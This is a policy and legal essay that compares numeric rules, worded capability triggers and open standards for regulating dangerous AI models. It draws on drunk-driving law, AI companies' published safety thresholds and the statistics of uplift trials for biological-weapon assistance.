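# Capability thresholds as legal triggers: between numeric rules and open standards

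## Rules, standards and the ways of marking out dangerous AI models

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model at which its developer takes on extra duties. A common example is the ability to significantly help a person with modest training obtain a biological weapon. Some AI companies include such thresholds in their published safety policies, and legislators have started to write them into law. Once somebody judges that a model has reached the threshold, the developer may have to test it further, guard it more closely or report on it to a government.

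A capability trigger is a clause that ties legal duties to what an AI model can do. It is less exact than a numeric threshold, such as 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, but more specific than a general duty to avoid unreasonable risk. Lawyers call exact provisions rules and general ones standards, and they have long argued about the two. The choice between them affects how well people can predict their obligations and who decides doubtful cases, so it matters to developers and regulators whether a capability trigger works like a rule or a standard.

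### Rules and standards

Lawmakers settle the content of a legal rule before people act, whereas a judge, jury or official settles the content of a legal standard when applying it. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard scholar of law and economics, used this difference in timing to distinguish the two in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which compares their costs. The usual example of a rule is a speed limit. As Korobkin explains in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000), under a limit of 65 miles per hour, a driver who goes faster has broken the law and a driver at 65 or below has not, whatever the other circumstances. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, and a driver may learn only afterwards, from a court, what speed was reasonable in the conditions.

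California's driving law includes a rule, a standard and a provision that lies between them. The rule makes it a crime to drive with 0.08% or more alcohol in the blood. It is a separate crime to drive "under the influence", which means that alcohol has appreciably impaired the driver's ability, compared with that of an ordinarily prudent and cautious person in full possession of their faculties. This ban lies between a rule and a standard because it specifies the condition that worries the legislature but leaves a jury to find that condition from evidence such as slurred speech. The Supreme Court of California's *People v. McNeal* (2009) explains how the two offenses differ. The standard is the duty of reasonable care, which applies in civil suits. Judges use the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025) to instruct juries that drivers must keep a lookout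 and control their vehicles, and that a driver who fails to use reasonable care is negligent.

California's first drunk-driving statute, in 1913, set a vague standard by prohibiting any "intoxicated person" from driving. Legislators later changed the wording to "under the influence", and in 1969 they added a presumption that a driver with a blood-alcohol level of 0.10% was under the influence. Prosecutors still lost cases, because drivers at any level could escape conviction by raising a doubt about whether they were intoxicated. So in 1981 the legislature made driving at that level a crime in itself, and in 1989 it lowered the limit to 0.08%.

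That kind of certainty has a drawback, which the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer describes in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). Every rule generalizes from some reason for having it. A legislature that wants only responsible people to drive might set a minimum age of sixteen. That limit is over-inclusive because it bars some responsible fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it admits some reckless adults. On Schauer's account, a generalization is a rule only so far as it is entrenched, meaning that people follow it even where it fits its reason badly. If officials may let a responsible fifteen-year-old drive, the age limit is only a rule of thumb.

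The blood-alcohol limit is too lenient for some drivers and too strict for others. NHTSA, the US government's road-safety agency, counted 2,028 deaths in 2024 in alcohol-related crashes where a driver had a level from 0.01% to 0.07%, which is under the limit in most of the country. Alcohol may not have caused all of those crashes, but the agency describes reduced coordination and difficulty steering at 0.05%, the limit in Utah and no other state. Drivers at 0.08% are on average about four times as likely to crash as sober ones, but the signs of impairment differ from person to person. Some people presumably drive well enough at 0.08% but are still guilty of an offense.

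Besides misfit, rules have a weakness that comes from language. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), imagined a rule that no vehicle may enter a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a bicycle, an airplane or a pair of roller skates shares only some of a car's features, and the word "vehicle" does not settle whether the rule applies. Hart called this open texture, and thought that better drafting could reduce it but never remove it. One cause is ignorance of fact, since legislators cannot foresee every combination of circumstances. The other is indeterminacy of aim. The people who banned cars to keep a park quiet never decided whether that quiet mattered more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because the question had not come up. Whoever decides the toy-car case has to settle that question as well as interpret the word.

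Hart also thought that rules work where one easily identifiable fact outweighs nearly everything around it. Legislators can ban killing outright, with a few exceptions, because so little else changes our view of it. A standard such as reasonable care suits a field where circumstances vary too much for a rule, but which still "covers familiar features of common experience", so that a court can draw on shared judgments of what is reasonable. Jurors can draw on common experience of drunkenness and driving, but very few people have any experience of what it takes to make a biological weapon.

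A numeric threshold avoids most of the problems of interpreting words, but someone has to measure whether it has been crossed. In *McNeal*, the police stopped a man who had driven through two red lights, and an hour later his breath sample indicated a blood alcohol level of 0.10%. A breath machine estimates that level by assuming that 2,100 milliliters of breath hold as much alcohol as one milliliter of blood, although in one group of experimental subjects the true ratio ranged from 1,706 to 3,063. Defendants used to challenge their results on this ground. In 1989 the legislature wrote the conversion into the offense by defining the limit as grams of alcohol per 100 milliliters of blood or per 210 liters of breath. As the Supreme Court of California explains, a driver charged under the 0.08% limit can no longer dispute the ratio, but a driver charged with impairment still can. In *McNeal*,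 a defense expert testified that the machine had a margin of error of 0.02 points and that its results were unreliable. The jury convicted the man of driving under the influence but could not agree on the charge of exceeding the 0.08% limit.

### Forms in between

Lawmakers have several established ways to mix rules and standards. One is the rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that follows from a simple fact unless the affected party proves otherwise. *Vehicle Code section 23610* attaches presumptions to the impairment offense. Below 0.05% the law presumes that the driver was not under the influence, at 0.08% it presumes the opposite, and between the two it presumes nothing. Another is a list of factors. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 706. Basic Speed Law* (2025) tells jurors that a reasonable speed depends on circumstances such as traffic, weather, visibility and road conditions,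 but not how much weight to give each one. A third is the catalog, which *Catalogs* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2015) defines as a list of specific items with a residual category for others of the same kind. The paper's example is a ban on leaving "an unattended dog, cat, or another pet" in a parked vehicle. The ban is not a standard, because a court cannot excuse someone who left a dog there, whatever the reason, and it is not a rule, because a court may extend it to rabbits. The court may not extend it to alligators merely because they too deserve protection, since it decides only the factual question of which animals people ordinarily keep as pets.

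### Three ways to mark out an AI model

A law about dangerous AI models has to specify which models it covers. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe thresholds as a tool for determining which entities a policy covers, for instance by the amount of computation or the number of users. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise policymakers to be ready to revise the values and, if need be, replace the metric.

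The simplest kind is a compute threshold, set at an amount of computation used in training. During training, computers adjust a model's internal numbers until it predicts its data well, and training compute is the total arithmetic this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens compute to the distance a car has traveled, not its speed. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and others can verify it afterwards. Because training the most advanced models costs millions of dollars, a high threshold also exempts small firms and university researchers.

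Even this number depends on a counting convention, as the breath test depended on its ratio. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large and varied body of data. They leave out earlier trial runs and later fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data. The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

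Compute matters to a regulator only because it correlates with ability, and the correlation is loose. A model's average prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises, but particular skills can arrive in jumps. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, though for many tasks only complete success counts. Better algorithms weaken the correlation further. Research cited in the article estimated that, for language models, they had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a given model three years later with a sixteenth of the compute, and a fixed threshold would miss the newer model. The article recommends treating a compute threshold as a filter that triggers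 closer scrutiny.

A capability trigger refers directly to what a model can do. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, described models that could pose a serious risk by, among other things, "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Someone has to run an evaluation, a test of what a model can do, to find out whether it has that property, because a training log doesn't show it. Many evaluations resemble school exams. The developers of GPT-4 and of Google's PaLM 2, for example, used a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, along with exams meant for people. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test or study of whether a model can perform a harmful task or help people perform one.

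The remaining option is an open duty, such as a duty not to create unreasonable risk. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, that frontier AI systems "should be safe and secure", and contrasts it with a specific rule that developers must evaluate their systems by a prescribed protocol. An open duty has no threshold in the California report's sense. It applies to every developer, and a court or regulator decides afterwards how much care a particular model required. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with such principles, under close oversight, while safety practices are immature and regulators lack expertise, and moving toward rules later. They add that the right degree of specificity can vary by requirement.

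The three devices correspond fairly well to the three driving norms. Lawmakers use compute as a measurable proxy for dangerous ability, just as they use blood alcohol as a proxy for impairment. The capability trigger corresponds to "under the influence", and the open duty to reasonable care. The parallel is weakest on how stable the measure is, because a given amount of compute yields a more capable model every year, while alcohol affects drivers today much as it did in 1981.

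### Five questions

Rules and standards are the two ends of a scale, and a norm near the middle may resemble a rule in one respect and a standard in another. Five questions distinguish these respects.

1. Did lawmakers fix the content before the party acted? This is Kaplow's test. For the 0.08% limit they did, down to the conversion ratio, and for reasonable care they did not. Hart describes a middle course, in which a legislature demands a "safe system" of work and an agency spells out by regulation what that means for each industry before anyone faces a penalty.

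2. Can the party tell in advance whether the norm covers it? Fixed content does not guarantee this. A driver can watch a speedometer, but NHTSA warns that it is very difficult for people to assess their own blood-alcohol level, and that a failure to notice impairment is often itself a symptom. The limit is public, and the person it binds may still have to guess.

3. Would competent deciders agree on the same facts? Two officers with the same radar reading will agree. Two juries who hear the same account of bloodshot eyes and a missed red light may not. Vague words do not always produce disagreement, however, since some cases are extreme enough for anyone to recognize.

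4. May the decider look past the wording to its purpose? Lon Fuller, a Harvard legal philosopher, put this to Hart in 1958. Suppose that patriots want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, reads Fuller as denying that anyone can know whether the truck falls under the ban without asking what the ban is for. Hart thought the plain cases needed no such inquiry. Legal systems differ in how much of it they allow, and the direction matters too. To admit a guide dog despite a "No dogs allowed" sign seems a smaller assertion of power than to read the sign as excluding bears and pigs.

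5. Who holds the remaining discretion? Schauer compares a police officer who enforces a limit of 55 miles per hour with one whose instructions are to "ensure safe driving". The first decides how fast a car was going. The second also decides how fast is too fast. For this reason Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) treats rules as devices for allocating power among decision-makers. With a measured quantity, part of that power goes to whoever designs the measurement. Robert Borkenstein, who invented the breathalyzer, testified that researchers and members of the National Safety Council knew 2,300 to 1 to be the more accurate ratio of breath to blood. They adopted 2,100 because they preferred to err in the driver's favor.

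## The parts of a capability trigger

Writing a capability trigger involves seven choices: the harmful task, the people the model might help, the baseline for comparison, the amount of help that counts, the testing conditions, the certainty required, and the certifier, who has the authority to declare that a model has crossed the threshold. The last choice also covers what the developer must do after that declaration.

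An inequality can express the same definition. Let s(M) be the share of attempts at the task in which the chosen people would succeed with the model, and s(B) the share in which they would succeed with only the baseline tools. The difference between them is the model's uplift. If d is the amount of help that counts and c the certainty required, the duty begins when the certifier concludes from the tests that

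Pr[ s(M) − s(B) ≥ d ] ≥ c

Companies write their triggers in words, but every symbol still needs a value, and the certifier has to supply any that the drafters leave out. Drafters can also word each part loosely or tightly, as these invented examples show.

| Part | Loose wording | Tight wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful task | "cause mass harm" | "produce any agent on the attached list" |
| People helped | "malicious actors" | "one person with a biology degree and $50,000" |
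| Baseline | none given | "internet search, and no AI model released after 2023" |
| Amount of help | "significantly" | "by ten percentage points or more" |
| Testing conditions | "after appropriate testing" | "the 20 tasks in the attached protocol, 100 attempts at each" |
| Certainty | "could" | "with at least 90% confidence" |
| Certifier and consequence | "the developer will respond suitably" | "the regulator rules within 30 days, and no release may precede the listed safeguards" |

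### The wording of company thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks contain working examples of such clauses. These published policies state capability thresholds and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold for non-novel weapons if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". It reaches the threshold for novel weapons if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing them. This wording is from version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on December 2 and still lists that version as current.

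OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a comparable level called High. A model reaches High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" (help they would not otherwise have had) that enables them to "create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but on September 1 it was still using the framework to classify a new model, Astra (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

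These clauses name different tasks. OpenAI's covers only creating the threat, while Anthropic's non-novel clause also requires deploying it. A model that helped people make a pathogen but not spread it would seem to meet only OpenAI's wording. OpenAI's evaluations go beyond its clause, covering five stages from the first idea to the release of the weapon. Anthropic's clause is broader in one respect, because "obtain" would include theft or purchase.

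The task also specifies how severe the result must be. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In a footnote, Anthropic limits its novel-weapons clause to weapons whose consequences could be at least as bad as those of COVID-19, which killed millions. The non-novel clause has no such footnote. Anthropic explains what it means by catastrophic risk, giving existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples, but declines to adopt any statutory definition. A chemical attack that killed 2,000 people would therefore count as severe harm for OpenAI, but whether it would count as "catastrophic damages" for Anthropic is open to interpretation.

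The two companies describe the people helped in similar terms. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as its example of a basic technical background. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". The word "relevant" could matter, because a software engineer has a technical degree but may never have handled a cell culture. A model might help a biology graduate complete the laboratory work but not the engineer. Neither clause specifies how much money, time or equipment the person has. Anthropic is more specific about novel weapons, for which it describes the people helped as a "well-resourced team". Its example is a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top-tier international programs.

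OpenAI's baseline is "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", before the release of ChatGPT. Anthropic's novel-weapons clause covers work that would "otherwise" require recruiting a leading specialist, and a footnote explains that "otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. That baseline includes GPT-4, so help from GPT-4 does not count toward the threshold. The non-novel clause has no stated baseline. Its certifier could compare a new model with a library, today's search engines or last year's models, and the answer might depend on which they chose.

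Fixing the baseline year prevents small increases in help from adding up unnoticed. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by three percentage points over the model before it. If the certifier compares each model only with its predecessor, every increase will look small. Comparing the fifth model with the tools of 2021 would show a fifteen-point increase. However, a fixed baseline becomes outdated. Testers in 2030 will have trouble finding volunteers who work as people did in 2021, and restricting one model does little good if equally helpful ones are freely available.

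OpenAI deals with that last problem by changing the consequence instead of the baseline. It may lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High capability without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The state of the market therefore doesn't affect whether a model is High, but it can affect what OpenAI then has to do.

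None of the three clauses gives a number for the amount of help. "Significantly help" could cover saving someone an expert-level literature search or turning certain failure into likely success. OpenAI's "enables" seems to require more, since a person who would have succeeded without the model, only more slowly, was already able. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that "functionally substitute" replaced "significantly help" in Anthropic's novel-weapons clause. The new wording sets a different kind of test, in which the certifier compares a team that has the model with a team that has recruited a world-leading specialist. The model must help as much as the specialist would have, which may be a great deal.

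OpenAI and Anthropic do use numbers in their thresholds for automated AI research. OpenAI's highest level includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the rate of progress. Developers can observe their own research more easily than attempts to build a weapon.

The novel-weapons clause is less exact than Anthropic's four footnotes make it look. They cover the scale of harm, the team's resources, the baseline year and the "small number" of world-leading specialists, but only the note on scale, which refers to COVID-19, states a condition. The other three begin as examples, and the one on specialists reads, in full, "E.g., hundreds." A certifier who thought that 2,000 people had the necessary expertise could still apply the clause without contradicting it. In Schauer's terms, the numbers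 are not entrenched. They do narrow the argument, because anyone who wanted to use the models of 2026 as the baseline would have to explain why the example was wrong.

Making one part of a trigger precise does not make the others precise. Two certifiers who agree on the baseline year and the size of the team may still reach opposite conclusions about the same model if they disagree about what it takes to substitute for a specialist.

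### Testing, certainty and consequence

The testing conditions are missing from all three clauses, so a reader has to look for them elsewhere. OpenAI describes how its testers approach elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. They use the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that give a model tools and organize its work. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the internal numbers that let others run and modify it, the testing should take account of further training by outsiders. These instructions are fairly specific about the kind of effort but not the amount.

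Anthropic is more open-ended, saying it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. An early version of its policy used a figure of 1% of compute for elicitation, which the company later replaced with a requirement to match the effort it expects from potential adversaries. After testing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the specialists in the novel-weapons clause. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that this conclusion depended mostly on human-run exercises in which experts and non-experts sought help from models that failed to provide strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. Other testers could reasonably choose different participants and judge their conversations differently.

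The level of certainty a trigger requires is easy to overlook because it can depend on small words such as "can" and "could". But it can change when a duty begins, as OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. On September 1, after further evaluations, it announced that it now believed Astra met the threshold. Although the threshold had not changed, a duty that begins when a developer cannot rule out a capability would have started in early August, some weeks before one that begins when the developer believes the capability is present.

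In OpenAI's framework, several groups in practice share the role of certifier. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these, and a board committee oversees its decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next.

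The policies differ more in what happens after a model crosses a threshold than in who certifies the crossing. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability, and security controls while it develops one. At the Critical level, its policy is to halt further development until it has specified sufficient safeguards and controls. Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For non-novel weapons, it plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include filters, access controls and security measures. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but does not guarantee it. So even after a model has crossed the threshold, someone has to decide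 again what "significantly" means, now for the remaining risk.

### From compute to risk

A capability trigger is one of several kinds of threshold, which differ in what someone has to measure. A compute threshold depends on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A benchmark-score threshold depends on a model's result on a fixed test, such as 80% on a set of questions. A risk threshold depends on expected harm, which combines the harm's likelihood and severity.

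*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats compute as a proxy for risk and capability as a better one. Regulators care about harm, but they cannot yet estimate it reliably for AI. It is easier to evaluate what a model can do. If that is also impractical, perhaps because the model does not exist yet, regulators can ask how much compute its developer will use. Each step away from risk makes measurement easier but leaves out more of the factors that determine harm.

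Other industries do set risk thresholds directly. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an industry brief, attributes aviation's success to empirical data and well-understood ways of failing. AI lacks a comparable record of accidents and a settled account of how they would happen.

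The risk from a model's capability depends partly on how often people attempt attacks, which no test of the model can measure. The expected number of extra deaths a year is the number of attempted attacks a year, times the increase in the chance that each succeeds, times the deaths from a success. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two attempts a year, that a model raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and that a success kills 10,000 people. The model then adds 2 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 20 expected deaths a year. If there is only one attempt every fifty years, it adds 0.2. The risk differs by a factor of a hundred, although the model's capability is the same in both cases.

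Koessler and her colleagues suggest reversing this reasoning to choose a capability threshold. A regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then uses a risk model, which maps the paths from a capability to a harm, to work out how capable an AI model may be before it needs safeguards. If the regulator in the example would accept one extra expected death a year, it could tolerate a rise in the chance of success of 0.005 percentage points if there were two attempts a year, or 0.5 points if there were one every fifty years. Uncertainty about the attackers therefore makes the threshold uncertain too, even though the resulting clause mentions only what the AI model can do.

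For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not determine them, and want companies to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They warn that a strict risk threshold would give developers an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. But they also argue that a company that sets an acceptable level of risk beforehand will find it harder to talk itself into accepting whatever level its new model poses. That benefit is weaker for a threshold written in words, since a company can also persuade itself that the help a model gives is not "significant".

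Capability thresholds mainly omit the context in which a model is used. The same model poses less risk if it has good filters or if only a few vetted laboratories can use it. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that capability thresholds alone may miss such context, but considers them an effective compromise between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. It also describes a variant, the outcome-based threshold, which begins with an intolerable outcome and a set of scenarios that could lead to it. Testers then assess whether a model could "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios. This restores some of the context, but testers need a baseline to apply "uniquely", just as they do for "counterfactual".

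Replacing a capability threshold with a compute threshold means relying on a number available before training instead of the model's actual behavior. Anthropic uses capability thresholds in its own policy, but in its June 2026 proposal for a law, it recommended covering developers whose models need more than 10^25 FLOP and who also exceed a limit on AI revenue or research spending (Anthropic, 2026). It added that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls.

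A benchmark score lies between compute and capability. It reflects what a model does, and anyone with the test can check it, but it covers only the questions on the test. OpenAI uses such scores as what it calls indicative thresholds, which are results, fixed beforehand, that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. A score can start the inquiry, but the final determination rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were.

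### One duty in three drafts

Suppose a legislature wants developers to install certain safeguards before they release a model that could help people make biological weapons. It considers three drafts.

1. The duty applies to any model that scores 80% or more on Protocol 4. This imaginary test protocol has 200 questions about solving problems in laboratory work, and allows one attempt at each, with web search and no other tools.

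2. The duty applies to any model that can significantly help a science graduate obtain a known biological weapon, compared with internet search and the AI models of 2023.

3. A developer must not release any model in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of mass casualties.

An imaginary model called Larch scores 76% on Protocol 4. A university group then writes a scaffold that lets Larch plan its work and check its answers, which raises its score to 84%. In a separate trial, 100 science graduates attempt a harmless laboratory procedure chosen to resemble part of the work on a weapon. Of the 50 who have Larch, 15 succeed, compared with 10 of the 50 who have only the baseline tools. The developer plans to offer Larch to the public with a filter that blocks most questions about weapons.

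Under the test-score draft, Larch is exempt. The protocol allows only web search, so the 84% does not count. Two officials who read the same results will agree on this. The developer knew the pass mark in advance and could have stopped improving Larch at 79%. The legislature, or whoever wrote the protocol for it, decided what counted as dangerous when it chose the questions and the pass mark.

Under the worded-capability draft, both scores are evidence. A certifier has to decide whether testing with the scaffold better reflects what an attacker could do, and whether results on a harmless procedure are a good guide to results on a harmful one. The trial shows a gain of ten percentage points, from 20% to 30%, but it had so few participants that the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +27 points. If the certifier treats ten points as significant and the trial is the only evidence,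 the chance that the true gain is at least that large is roughly even. A certifier who must be 90% sure that Larch has the capability would therefore exempt it, but one who can exempt it only by ruling the capability out would not. The draft doesn't specify which standard applies.

The filter doesn't affect this result if the certifier tests Larch without its refusals, as OpenAI does with its own models. It matters a great deal under the unreasonable-risk draft, because a court would consider how easily people could get around the filter, what better protection would have cost, how useful Larch is to medical researchers and whether similar models were already available. The court might well decide these questions only after someone had misused the model.

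The drafts diverge further if the facts change. If the developer offers Larch only to twelve vetted hospitals, the risk falls sharply, but the score and the capability stay the same. If instead the questions in Protocol 4 leak into Larch's training data, its score might rise to 90%. The test-score draft would then cover Larch, even though it had become no better at helping anyone in a laboratory.

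A developer can also use the three approaches in sequence, and OpenAI's framework comes close to this. Automated tests with preset scores flag a model, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether it has the capability, and the group then assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The first step works much like the test-score draft. In the last step, the group weighs many of the same facts a court would weigh under the unreasonable-risk draft, but before release and inside the company.

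## What "significant help" toward a biological weapon means

Since 2023, researchers have run experiments with volunteers to measure how much AI models help people with work related to biological weapons. A certifier deciding whether a model's help is "significant" or "meaningful" will look to those experiments for evidence. So far the results have varied with the baseline, the participants and the task, and most trials have been too small to show whether a model is above or below a threshold. If the results were clear and stable, "significantly help" would work in practice much like a blood-alcohol limit.

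### The arithmetic of uplift

In the simplest uplift trial, researchers divide volunteers at random into two groups. One group may use the model, and the other, the control group, has only the baseline tools. The researchers then count how many people in each group succeed. If p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it, they can compare the two by subtraction or by division:

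difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁ / p₀

Measuring help as a ratio and measuring it as a difference can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model, Birch, raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3%, and another, Cedar, raises it from 40% to 60%. Birch triples the chance but adds only 2 percentage points, while Cedar multiplies it by 1.5 and adds 20 points. A threshold of "twice as likely to succeed" would cover only Birch, and a threshold of ten percentage points would cover only Cedar.

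The difference is closer to what a regulator cares about. If a thousand novices tried, Birch would add 20 successes and Cedar 200. The ratio may carry over better from a trial to the outside world, where nobody provides equipment and everyone's chances are presumably lower. But it becomes unstable when very few people in the control group succeed, and it is undefined when none do.

Chance affects both measures. Suppose that 5 of 50 people succeed without a model and 10 of 50 succeed with it, so that the ratio is 2. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

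√(1/10 − 1/50 + 1/5 − 1/50) ≈ 0.51

Multiplying and dividing 2 by e^(1.96 × 0.51), which is about 2.7, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 5.4. The result is therefore consistent with a model that hinders people slightly or one that makes them five times as likely to succeed. If a law set its threshold at a ratio of 2, this trial could not show whether the model had crossed it.

With about 200 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%. That would show only that the model helps, because if the trial found exactly those two rates, the 95% confidence interval for their ratio would run from 1.2 to 3.3, which includes values below the threshold of 2. If a model truly tripled the success rate, from 10% to 30%, researchers would need about 540 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the ratio was above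 2. None of the trials described below had more than 90 people in a group.

### Written tests

Written exams are the easiest evidence to gather because they require no human volunteers. The best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organization SecureBio and its partners published in 2025. Its questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories. In its hardest format, a model must pick every correct statement from a list and none of the incorrect ones. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models.

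Such a test can supply an exact threshold. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic set the threshold for this exam at the experts' average score of 22.1%. An earlier, weaker Claude model already scored above it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published in November, shows that newer models score much higher. On the questions without images, where experts scored 21.1%, Reflection's model Beam scored 52% and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%. On a related test about dangerous human pathogens, all 13 models in Reflection's comparison beat the expert reference score, and anyone can download their weights.

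Reflection still rates Beam's effect on biological risk as limited, because it judges that the model adds almost nothing to what comparable open models already offer. If a legislature had adopted the average expert's score as its trigger in 2025, the rule would have been easy to apply, but it would now cover many models, including some whose developers see no reason for special concern.

An exam also measures what a model knows, whereas uplift concerns what people can do with the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of questions and computer-based tasks. Ten people without scientific training did most of the written questions, alternating between using AI models and using the internet alone. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each.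 Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with AI could consult several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, in the second half of the study, Claude Opus 4.

On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with the models, above the experts' 22.2%. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate across all the tasks. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, repeats 4.16 as if it were a multiple of accuracy. A statute with a threshold of "four times as accurate" would have to specify which ratio it meant, because this result meets the threshold only as an odds ratio.

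AI produced no uplift in one task, a virology design challenge in which novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. The organizers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the task therefore tested how well participants could read the right literature rather than find it. If they are right, much of a model's help with such tasks may be finding a document that a better-informed control group would already have.

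### Planning trials

In a planning trial, participants write a plan for an attack, or for part of the work on a weapon, and experts grade the plan without anyone carrying it out.

Two early trials found no statistically significant uplift. RAND, an American research institute, gave some small teams internet access alone and others a language model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial had 15 teams, used models from the summer of 2023, and produced a p-value of 0.64. This means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time. In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the model raised the experts'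 average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the two trials reveal little about current ones.

In 2025, Anthropic put numbers on the word "significant". Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the results. Anthropic then compared the average grade of people using a model with that of a control group. It judged that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. The control group averaged 25%. People with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, a ratio of 2.53, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, a ratio of 1.70. Because Opus 4's ratio was close to 2.8, Anthropic decided it could not rule out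 that the model would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds.

These ratios are imprecise. Anthropic gives the grades for the control group and for Opus 4 as plus or minus 13 points. Even if that is only the standard deviation (the typical spread between individuals), the 95% interval for the Opus 4 ratio with nine people per group runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, which includes the line at 2.8. The upper line could not be reached, because with a control group average of 25%, even perfect grades in the other group give a ratio of only 4.

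The ratios also compare average grades rather than success rates. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. If one such failure ruins a plan, nobody in any group succeeded, and the ratio of success rates is undefined. Anthropic regards written plans as a much weaker proxy for real attacks than its risk analysis assumed, and says it used similar thresholds anyway to be cautious.

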